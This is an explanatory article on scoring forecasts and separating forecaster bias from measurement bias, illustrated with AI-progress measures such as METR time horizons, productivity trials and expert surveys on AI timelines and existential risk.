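# Correcting forecasts for systematic bias when outcomes are hard to measure

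## Scored forecasts and outcomes that are hard to measure

A forecast states how large a quantity will be or how likely an event is. Forecasters check their accuracy by comparing their past forecasts with what happened. If their numbers were too high year after year, they can lower the next one by about the usual error. Both steps require an accurate record of what happened, which may not exist for much of what people now want to forecast about artificial intelligence (AI).

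Two trials by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, illustrate the difficulty. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which 16 experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists had forecast 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2026) then ran a larger trial with newer tools and estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for programmers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. METR considered these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most.

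The forecasters were probably wrong about the first trial, since its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, far from all three forecasts. Nobody can say whether the forecasts for the second trial were wrong. A new recruit who had forecast a 30% saving and then saw a recorded saving of 4% may have been badly wrong, or may have been right about an effect that the trial did not detect.

The *true outcome* is the quantity or event that the forecast is about, whether or not anyone can observe it. The *recorded outcome* is the value that someone scores the forecast against. Naveau and Bessac (2018), statisticians who work on weather forecasts, make the same distinction between the hidden truth and the observation in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*. They warn that scoring against a faulty observation can lead to choosing the wrong forecaster.

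### Forecasts and their resolution

A *probability forecast* assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A *numerical forecast* predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's highest temperature. It can be a single number or a probability distribution over all possible values, which shows how unsure the forecaster is.

Either sort needs *resolution*, which means fixing the recorded outcome by rules set in advance. The rules for the rain question would name a weather station, a period of hours and a minimum amount of rain. These rules matter because they determine what forecasts are scored against. In METR's first trial, the economists and machine-learning experts had to predict the trial's own estimate, so an expert who knew the true effect of AI on these programmers would still have missed if that estimate had been wrong.

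### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and a recorded outcome into a number. Write $x$ for the stated probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *Brier score* is then

$$(x-y)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if it rains and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it stays dry.

The error is squared because using the plain distance between $x$ and $y$ as the penalty would reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Under the plain distance, reporting 70% gives a penalty of 0.3 on a wet day and 0.7 on a dry one, so the forecaster expects an average penalty of 0.42. Reporting 100% gives no penalty on a wet day and a penalty of 1 on a dry one, so the expected average is only 0.30.

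Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If they can do best in no other way, the rule is *strictly proper*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 was looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. His score passes the test, and a line of algebra shows why. If the forecaster believes the probability is $p$ and reports $x$, the expected Brier score is

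$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term depends only on how uncertain the event is. The forecaster controls the other term, which reaches its minimum of zero when $x = p$.

The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast of rain scores $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$ if it rains and $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ if it does not. This score is also strictly proper. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, over a set of independent events, the total score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the whole run of results. If a forecaster gave 70% to one event and 50% to another, and both happened, the total is 0.36 + 0.69 = 1.05, which is $-\ln 0.35$.

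Here is what a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain can expect from four different reports.

| Reported chance | Brier, rain | Brier, dry | Brier, expected | Log, rain | Log, dry | Log, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

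The honest report scores better under both rules. The rules differ in the bottom row, where a forecaster who was certain and wrong receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from published forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better average Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its average logarithmic score was infinite. Two strictly proper rules can therefore rank the same forecasters in opposite orders, and choosing between them means deciding how heavily to penalise forecasts that are confident and wrong.

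Meteorologists usually evaluate numerical forecasts that spread probability over many values with the *continuous ranked probability score*. It adds up the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most $z$" over every threshold $z$. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to 10 hours and 20 hours, and the outcome is 20 hours. At every threshold between 10 and 20, the forecaster gave a 50% chance to an event that didn't happen, so the Brier score is 0.25. At every other threshold the forecast was exactly right, so the Brier score is 0. The total is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 hours. If the forecast is a single number, the score is its distance from the outcome.

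Published scores follow different conventions, so comparing them requires checking which ones were used. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses Brier's original version of his score, which runs from 0 to 2, but most people now halve it, as above. Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better. Of the two forecasting platforms that Waghmare and Ziegel mention, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

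### Calibration, bias and noise

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 events a 70% chance, about 140 of them should happen. Calibration can only be judged over a whole record, because a single event can neither confirm nor refute a 70% forecast. A calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

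*Forecast bias* is the average of forecast minus true outcome over many forecasts, so a positive bias means the forecasts are too high on average. *Noise* is error that averages out to zero over many cases. If a forecaster misses by +10, −8, +3 and −5, the misses sum to zero, so the forecaster has noise but no bias. If a second forecaster misses by +9, +12, +8 and +11, the average miss of +10 is the bias, and the remainders (−1, +2, −2, +1) are noise. Subtracting a constant from every forecast can improve only the second forecaster's accuracy.

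A forecaster can also have no bias but poor calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives half of the events a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second happen. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 50%, but the forecaster is overconfident.

Records have errors of their own. *Measurement bias* is the average of recorded outcome minus true outcome, and for any single forecast

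forecast − recorded outcome = (forecast − true outcome) − (recorded outcome − true outcome).

A forecaster sees only the gap between the forecast and the record, not how much each differs from the true effect. The new recruit in METR's second trial who forecast a change of −30% against a record of −4% sees a gap of −26 points. That gap is consistent with a true effect of −30%, in which case the forecast was perfect and the record was 26 points too high. It is also consistent with a true effect of −15%, in which case the forecast was 15 points too low and the record was 11 points too high. Even a gap of zero doesn't prove that the forecast was accurate, because the forecast and the record could be biased by the same amount in the same direction.

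### Four measures of AI

Forecasts about AI mostly use one of four measures as the outcome.

A *benchmark score* is usually the share of a fixed set of test problems that an AI model solves. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which nearly every new model scores close to the top.

A *composite capability index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so people can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's version uses 41 benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using a method that educational researchers developed for students who took different exams.

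A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In the current method, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on each task and then fits a curve of the model's success against those times. The time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR (2026) warns that it is commonly misread as how long an AI can work on its own.

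*Uplift* is the factor by which AI help multiplies a person's or group's speed or output, with 1 meaning no effect. It is easy to confuse with the percentage of time saved. METR's programmers forecast a 24% saving in time, which is an uplift of 1/0.76, or about 1.3. The recorded result was a 19% increase in time, which is an uplift of 1/1.19, or about 0.84.

Time horizons are subject to both noise and measurement bias. At the start of April 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic had released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set and few were left to show its upper limit. Adding more hard tasks would narrow that interval, but it would not correct a bias that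 METR acknowledges. The people METR times know less about the work than a professional who does it every day, so the human times are probably too long. That would make every horizon too high as a measure of how much of such a professional's working time an AI can replace.

### Five ways an outcome can be hard to measure

Some outcomes are *counterfactual*, meaning they depend on what would have happened otherwise. One programmer in METR's first trial had to fix a tool that split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into several sentences. The programmer forecast that the job would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes. No one can know how long it would have taken with AI, because nobody can fix the same fault for the first time twice. A randomised trial addresses this problem by comparing averages over many tasks, but only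 for the tasks that people are willing to submit.

Sometimes the quantity measured is a *proxy*, which stands in for the outcome. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) notes that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Time horizons are also a proxy for usefulness at real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check most of the answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out eight months earlier, had about the same success rate on METR tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The models and tasks differ,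 so these figures can't be used to convert between the two kinds of task, but they are reason enough not to assume that a time horizon measured on METR's tasks also applies to office work.

Then there are figures that change after publication. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and revised the human time estimates for 26 existing tasks. In March it found a mistake in the curve-fitting. Each model's curve has two parameters, $h$ and $\beta$, and the horizon at success rate $p$ is

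$$h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is $h$. METR (2026) explains that until 3 March the fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty term, which affected the published horizons. A question that resolved in February could therefore have resolved differently in April, with no change in any AI system. Even careful resolution rules that specify which version counts cannot determine which is closer to the truth.

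Other outcomes can be measured only by someone's opinion. For an update in November 2026, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its own staff judged the results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. The designs may have been poor, or the staff may have been demanding and another panel would have passed a few. The result therefore settles a forecast of the share that METR's staff would accept, which was zero, but not a forecast of how good AI is at designing tests. Outcomes of this sort are becoming more common as AI masters the tasks that a computer can mark. The full title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

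Finally, the outcome may not be known for decades. Someone who says in 2026 that there is a 60% chance of AI being able to do every paid job by 2070 may wait 44 years for a score, and may have retired or died by then. One resolved question is also almost no evidence of calibration. It would take dozens of such forecasts, all resolved, to show whether the 60% should have been 40%, but people who have to act on the forecast need to know that now.

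## Where systematic error enters

*Systematic error* is the gap between forecasts and records that remains after the noise averages out. It can come from the forecaster, the wording of the question, the measurement of the outcome, or the choice of which forecasts to score. Forecasters and wording contribute to forecast bias, and faulty measurement produces measurement bias. Choosing which forecasts to score changes which cases the averages cover.

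### The forecaster

*Forecaster error* is the part of forecast bias that would remain however the question was worded. One cause is *anchoring*, which means starting from an available number and adjusting too little. Forecasters often start from the latest published figure, so anchoring makes their forecasts too low for rising quantities and too high for falling ones. If someone forecasts both the rising ability of AI models and the falling price of running them, these errors could cancel, leaving an average percentage error near zero even though almost every forecast was too close to the current value.

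Forecasters can also mistake exponential growth for linear growth. Suppose a time horizon has doubled from two hours to four in the past four months and keeps doubling at that rate. It will reach 32 hours after one year and 256 after two. A forecaster who adds two hours every four months predicts 10 and 16 hours, which is too low by 22 hours after one year and 240 after two. The average of those misses would be the wrong correction for both years.

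People may also favour outcomes that they want or that would make their own work more important. This bias is hard to prove in forecasts about AI, because the people with the most to gain from AI often know the most about it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic with adults in the United States. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's staff have a stake in fast progress, but they also work closely with the technology. The majorities in the two groups can't both be right about the Nobel-level discovery, and the survey doesn't show which is wrong.

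*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows a milder version of the same pattern. It compares experts with *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on short-range questions. The two groups mostly predict similar amounts of AI progress, but where they differ, the experts tend to predict more. This could be because they know more about AI or because they are more enthusiastic about it.

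### The question

*Question error* is the part of forecast bias that changes with the wording of a question about the same event. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes an extreme case in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them how likely humans were to be extinct by 2100. They answered in percentages, and the median was 5%. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked again. This time they answered in the form "1 in X", and the median was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

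The two median answers about extinction from any cause differ by a factor of 750,000. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of at least √750,000, or about 870. Both would be wrong by that factor if the true probability were about 1 in 17,000, and any other value would be closer to one median but further from the other.

It is unclear which median is worse. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. In a follow-up it removed the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest remaining number. Karger thinks they may be badly calibrated, or may only have wanted to convey that the risk is very low, in which case 1 in 15 million is not really an estimate.

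Percentages can push answers the other way. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 survey in which the lowest available answer was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so anyone who thought the risk was smaller had to overstate it. Karger also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she leaned towards optimism about the risk of extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%.

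At the time of the interview, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. In the comments on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. For example, if the factor of 750,000 shrank a thousandfold, answers in the two formats would still differ by a factor of 750.

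AI researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on wording. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks some of them when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others the same question about every *occupation*. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in every survey it has been decades later.

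The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance. The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
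|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed, but AI Impacts still cannot explain it. Grace and colleagues point out that the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations, unlike those asked about tasks, first had to predict when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to go. They may have chosen later dates because they had just pictured the hardest case.

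Some survey respondents may also have overlooked the instruction about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the occupations question as requiring "economic deployment", which the instruction rules out. Respondents could have misread the question in the same way.

Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. In 2023, the first group forecast a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, while the second forecast a 50% chance within 34 years.

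AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* recommends pooling the answers about tasks and occupations into a single range, with a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This stops readers from quoting whichever date suits them. It doesn't remove question error, because the truth need not lie between the answers to two badly worded questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a third wording, which covers only non-physical work, and reports an expert median of 2050. The institute surveyed a different group of people, so the difference from 2042 or 2098 is not due to wording alone.

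Sometimes the answers break a rule of probability, which shows an error even though nobody knows the outcome. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a median of 5% for the chance that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other researchers, asked about the same outcome caused by humans failing to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

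Merely asking for a probability also directs attention to the event. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* describes a survey in which researchers wrote about AI in their own words, and extinction was not their main worry. This is consistent with a 5% estimate, since people can think a disaster is possible and still worry more about something else.

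Errors can also arise in how survey answers are reported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report.

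Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, which might have raised people's expectations. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that "slow" would still be the best match if AI progressed less than that. Experts with low expectations could therefore still express them, but the scenarios may still have changed what experts expected. As Bouchard argued, testing this would require asking comparable people a second version of the question.

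### The measurement

A measurement error that stays constant does not harm forecasts of change. If a test always gives scores 10 points too high, a true rise from 50 to 60 is recorded as a rise from 60 to 70, which is still 10 points. *Drift*, a change in measurement bias over time, makes the recorded change wrong as well.

Proxies are especially prone to drift because the link between a proxy and its target can weaken. Suppose a company uses lines of code as a proxy for finished research projects. In the first year it finishes 100 projects of 1,000 lines each. In the second year it finishes 150, but its staff now use AI that writes longer programs, and each project takes 2,000 lines. Finished projects have risen by 50%, while lines of code have risen by 200%, from 100,000 to 300,000. A forecaster who correctly predicted 50% growth in projects appears to have been 150 percentage points too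 low. Checking the proxy in earlier years would not have revealed the problem, because code and projects had risen together until then.

Benchmark scores can overstate or understate gains in ability. If test problems leak into a model's training data, its score can rise without any gain in ability. Once a benchmark saturates, ability can keep rising while scores barely change. The same benchmark can therefore make a good forecaster look too cautious one year and too optimistic a few years later.

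### Selection

*Selection error* is the difference between the average bias of the scored forecasts and the average bias of all the forecasts someone wants to judge. It can mislead even if every record is correct.

Systematic error starts with the choice of questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025. As a group, the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on public attention to AI. The organisers would have found no bias if they had asked only about benchmarks, and would have concluded that the forecasters were too cautious if they had asked only about revenue. The forecasters' median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their good record on benchmarks is weak support for that date because their records on revenue and public attention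 are worse.

Early resolution can distort a record even when the choice of questions is fair. A question such as "Will this happen by the end of 2030?" can resolve as yes in any year before the deadline, but it usually cannot resolve as no until the deadline passes. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening within five years. About 40 will happen, or eight a year if they are evenly spread. After two years, 16 questions will have resolved, all as yes, so the observed rate among resolved questions will be 100% instead of 40%.

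The error is harder to see when questions of different lengths are mixed. If the forecaster also answers 100 one-year questions, again with calibrated forecasts of 40%, then 40 of them resolve as yes and 60 as no. After two years the forecaster has 116 resolved questions, of which 56 (48%) are yes. The forecasts look eight points too low, although they are calibrated. Waiting until each question's deadline before scoring it, even if the answer is known sooner, removes the error. Questions about whether something will last, such as whether a record will stand until 2030, cause the opposite error because they can resolve early only as no.

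Organisers also annul questions they cannot settle. This causes no systematic error if it happens at random, but measurements of AI often fail because a model has become too good for the test. Suppose a forecaster predicts a horizon of 20 hours for each of ten models, and five turn out to have horizons of 10 hours and five of 30 hours. The forecasts are right on average. If the test cannot measure anything above 24 hours and the organisers annul those five questions, the remaining forecasts are 10 hours too high. The same error can occur in an experiment, as when programmers held back tasks from METR's second trial.

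Who answers can also bias the results. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it found its respondents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risks, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a commenter on the institute's announcement. If the experts who stayed were unusually worried about those risks, their median overstates how worried experts are in general.

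### Why the gap cannot identify either bias

The gap for a single forecast combines two errors, and the same is true of averages. Let $f$ be the forecast, $t$ the true outcome and $r$ the recorded outcome, and let a bar stand for the average over all scored forecasts. Then

$$\bar f-\bar r=(\bar f-\bar t)-(\bar r-\bar t)=B_F-B_M$$

where $B_F$ is forecast bias and $B_M$ is measurement bias. Adding any number $c$ to both biases leaves the gap unchanged, since $(B_F+c)-(B_M+c)=B_F-B_M$. Collecting more forecasts doesn't help. Ten thousand of them might fix the average gap to within a fraction of a point, and $c$ could still be anything.

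As an example, take forecasts of the percentage of office tasks that AI can complete, averaged over many kinds of office.

| What happened | Forecast | True outcome | Record | Forecast bias | Measurement bias | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecasts, record too low | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | −20 | +20 |
| Forecasts too high, good record | 60 | 40 | 40 | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Both too high | 75 | 60 | 75 | +15 | +15 | 0 |
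| Both good | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the testers gave the AI less background information than an office worker would have, so it failed tasks it could have done in a real office. The forecaster had no bias but appears 20 points too optimistic. In the row below, the forecast and the record are the same, but the forecaster really was 20 points too optimistic. The rows differ only in the true outcome, which nobody can observe.

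In the third row, some of the test problems had leaked into the AI's training data, which raised the record by 15 points. The forecaster was also 15 points too high, so the errors cancel and the forecasts look perfect. If the testers replace the leaked problems, the record falls to 60, and a forecaster who still predicts 75 seems to have become too optimistic.

### What separates the two biases

A second measure can help if it has different faults. Comparing two measures of the same outcome shows the difference between their biases, but not the size of either. Adding more measures does not solve this, because each one adds another unknown bias along with one new independent comparison.

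Estimating a forecast's bias from flawed tests requires knowing something about the tests' faults. Suppose one test gives the AI too little information, so its 40% result must be too low, and another contains leaked problems, so its 70% result must be too high. The true figure lies between 40% and 70%. A forecast of 60% could be anything from 10 points too low to 20 points too high, but a forecast of 80% must be at least 10 points too high. If both tests contained leaked problems, close agreement between their results would be little evidence that either was accurate.

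Another approach uses a *calibration sample*, a set of cases in which the true outcome is known or someone has measured it much more accurately than usual. Applying the ordinary measure to those cases gives an estimate of $B_M$, and adding that to the gap gives $B_F$. METR (2026) used its first productivity trial in roughly this way. The programmers in that trial had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average, and METR later cited this as a reason to doubt survey responses about AI's benefits.

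Such a correction can change whether a forecast appears too low or too high. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will save 20% of working time, and workers in a survey report an average saving of 50%. The forecast looks 30 points too low. If the workers overestimate by 40 points, the true saving is 10%, and the forecast was 10 points too high. The correction assumes that the survey has the same bias as the calibration sample of 16 programmers using early-2025 tools. METR has evidence that the bias may vary. Its staff reported the smallest benefits of any group in its survey, perhaps because they remembered the earlier result.

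Calibration samples can expose question error as well. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and she first guessed below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the answer was about 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but researchers could ask many people many such questions to learn which wording produces the most accurate answers. If they then used that wording to ask about human extinction, they would be assuming that it also helps with events for which there are no statistics.

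Without another measure or a calibration sample, limits on one bias still give limits on the other. If measurement bias lies between $L$ and $U$, forecast bias lies between the gap plus $L$ and the gap plus $U$. For example, if forecasts are 20 points above the record, and the record is known to be between 5 and 15 points too low, the forecasts are between 5 and 15 points too high. If the record could be anywhere from 0 to 25 points too low, the forecasts could be anywhere from 5 points too low to 20 points too high, so even the direction of their bias is unknown.

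Knowing only the direction of a measurement error can be enough to show that a forecaster is biased. For example, METR's horizons are probably too high as a measure of how much of a professional's working time AI can replace. If so, someone whose forecasts of that quantity average two hours above METR's figures is at least two hours too high on average. Someone whose forecasts average two hours below them may be too low, too high or exactly right.

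## Testing forecasts for bias when outcomes are known

When the recorded outcome is correct, there is no measurement bias, so the average gap between forecasts and outcomes comes only from forecast bias and noise that has not averaged out. With enough forecasts, a statistical test can separate the two. Forecasts can be wrong in several ways, so there are several tests, and a forecaster can pass one and fail another.

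### Average error and regression

The simplest test uses the *mean signed error*, the forecast bias measured on the questions scored so far. Noise will almost always move it away from zero, so the tester compares it with its *standard error*, the standard deviation of the individual errors divided by the square root of their number. If an unbiased forecaster's errors are independent, their average will be more than about two standard errors from zero only one time in twenty.

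Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, tested forecasts of gross national product for the eleven years from 1953 to 1963. The forecasts in set E averaged $447.3 billion and the actual values averaged $458.1 billion, so the mean signed error was −$10.8 billion. The errors had a standard deviation of about $13 billion, so the standard error of the mean was 13/√11, or about $4 billion. The mean error was therefore 2.7 standard errors below zero, which is good evidence of bias.

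An average near zero can hide errors that depend on the size of the forecast. The forecasts in set G averaged $459.9 billion, only $1.8 billion too high. Mincer and Zarnowitz also fitted a straight line to the outcomes $y$ and forecasts $f$:

$$y = a + bf + \text{error}$$

If forecasts are right on average at every level, the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1. Set G had an intercept of 32.5 and a slope of 0.925. When its forecast was $350 billion, the line gives 32.5 + 0.925 × 350 = $356 billion, so the forecast was about $6 billion too low. When its forecast was $550 billion, the line gives $541 billion, so the forecast was about $9 billion too high. These errors mostly cancelled on average, so bias accounted for only 5% of G's mean squared error, while the slope accounted for 55%.

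A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too spread out, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. Anchoring on the latest figure would produce a slope above 1 in a regression of actual changes on predicted changes, because the predicted changes would be too small. The intercept alone does not measure the bias. Sets E and G both had intercepts of about 33, but E's forecasts were $11 billion too low on average and G's were slightly too high. The usual test is therefore a joint test of $a = 0$ and $b = 1$.

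It matters that the outcome is on the left of the equation, because outcomes include shocks that nobody could have foreseen and so vary more than even the best possible forecasts. Good forecasts will therefore be too low in the years when growth turned out fastest and too high in the years when it turned out slowest. For the same reason, a list of the most surprising advances in AI cannot show that forecasters are biased.

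### Reliability diagrams and the Brier score

A tester can group probability forecasts by stated probability and plot how often the events in each group happened. In this *reliability diagram*, a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from noise. If the stated probabilities are too high throughout, every point falls below the diagonal. If the forecaster is overconfident, the points fall below it at high probabilities and above it at low ones.

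Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 4 | 10% | +10 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | +10 |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | +10 |
| All (average 50%) | 100 | 40 | 40% | +10 |

All three points lie 10 points below the diagonal, and a line through them has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.10. The average Brier score is 0.178. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts, with stated probability $f_k$ and observed frequency $o_k$, and let $\bar o$ be the frequency over all questions. Then

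$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

*Reliability* is the average squared distance from the diagonal, so a lower value is better, despite the name. *Resolution* in Murphy's sense has nothing to do with resolving a question. It is higher when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. *Uncertainty* depends only on the events. For the table,

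- reliability = 0.10² = 0.010, since every gap is 10 points
- resolution = 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.4)² + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.072
- uncertainty = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240

and 0.010 − 0.072 + 0.240 = 0.178.

A bias of 10 percentage points in every forecast adds only 0.01 to the Brier score, so a respectable score is weak evidence that a forecaster is unbiased. Reliability also doesn't show the direction of the error, because it squares the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies. An overconfident but unbiased forecaster who instead said 0%, 40% and 80% would have almost the same reliability, 0.008.

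Siegert shows that each part is also a difference between two scores. Replacing the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies of 10%, 40% and 70% would lower the score by 0.010, to 0.168, and that reduction is the reliability term. Forecasting the overall frequency of 40% for every question would score 0.240, and the difference between that and 0.168 is the resolution term. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (Bröcker and Bach, 2025) sets out the same split for any proper scoring rule. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can improve reliability but not resolution, because adjusting the numbers cannot add knowledge that the forecaster lacked.

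Forecasts appear to have better resolution when they are measured against an easy baseline. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had risen over the period. Using the continuous ranked probability score, the forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when measured against the historical average, but 0.043 when measured against a simple forecast based on the previous summer. Most measures of AI also have a strong trend, so almost any forecaster would look skilled compared with the historical average.

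Small groups inflate the reliability term. Noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the 100 forecasts in the table an average reliability of 0.0057, more than half of the 0.010 above. If every forecast has its own group, each observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the split therefore makes recalibration look more useful than it is.

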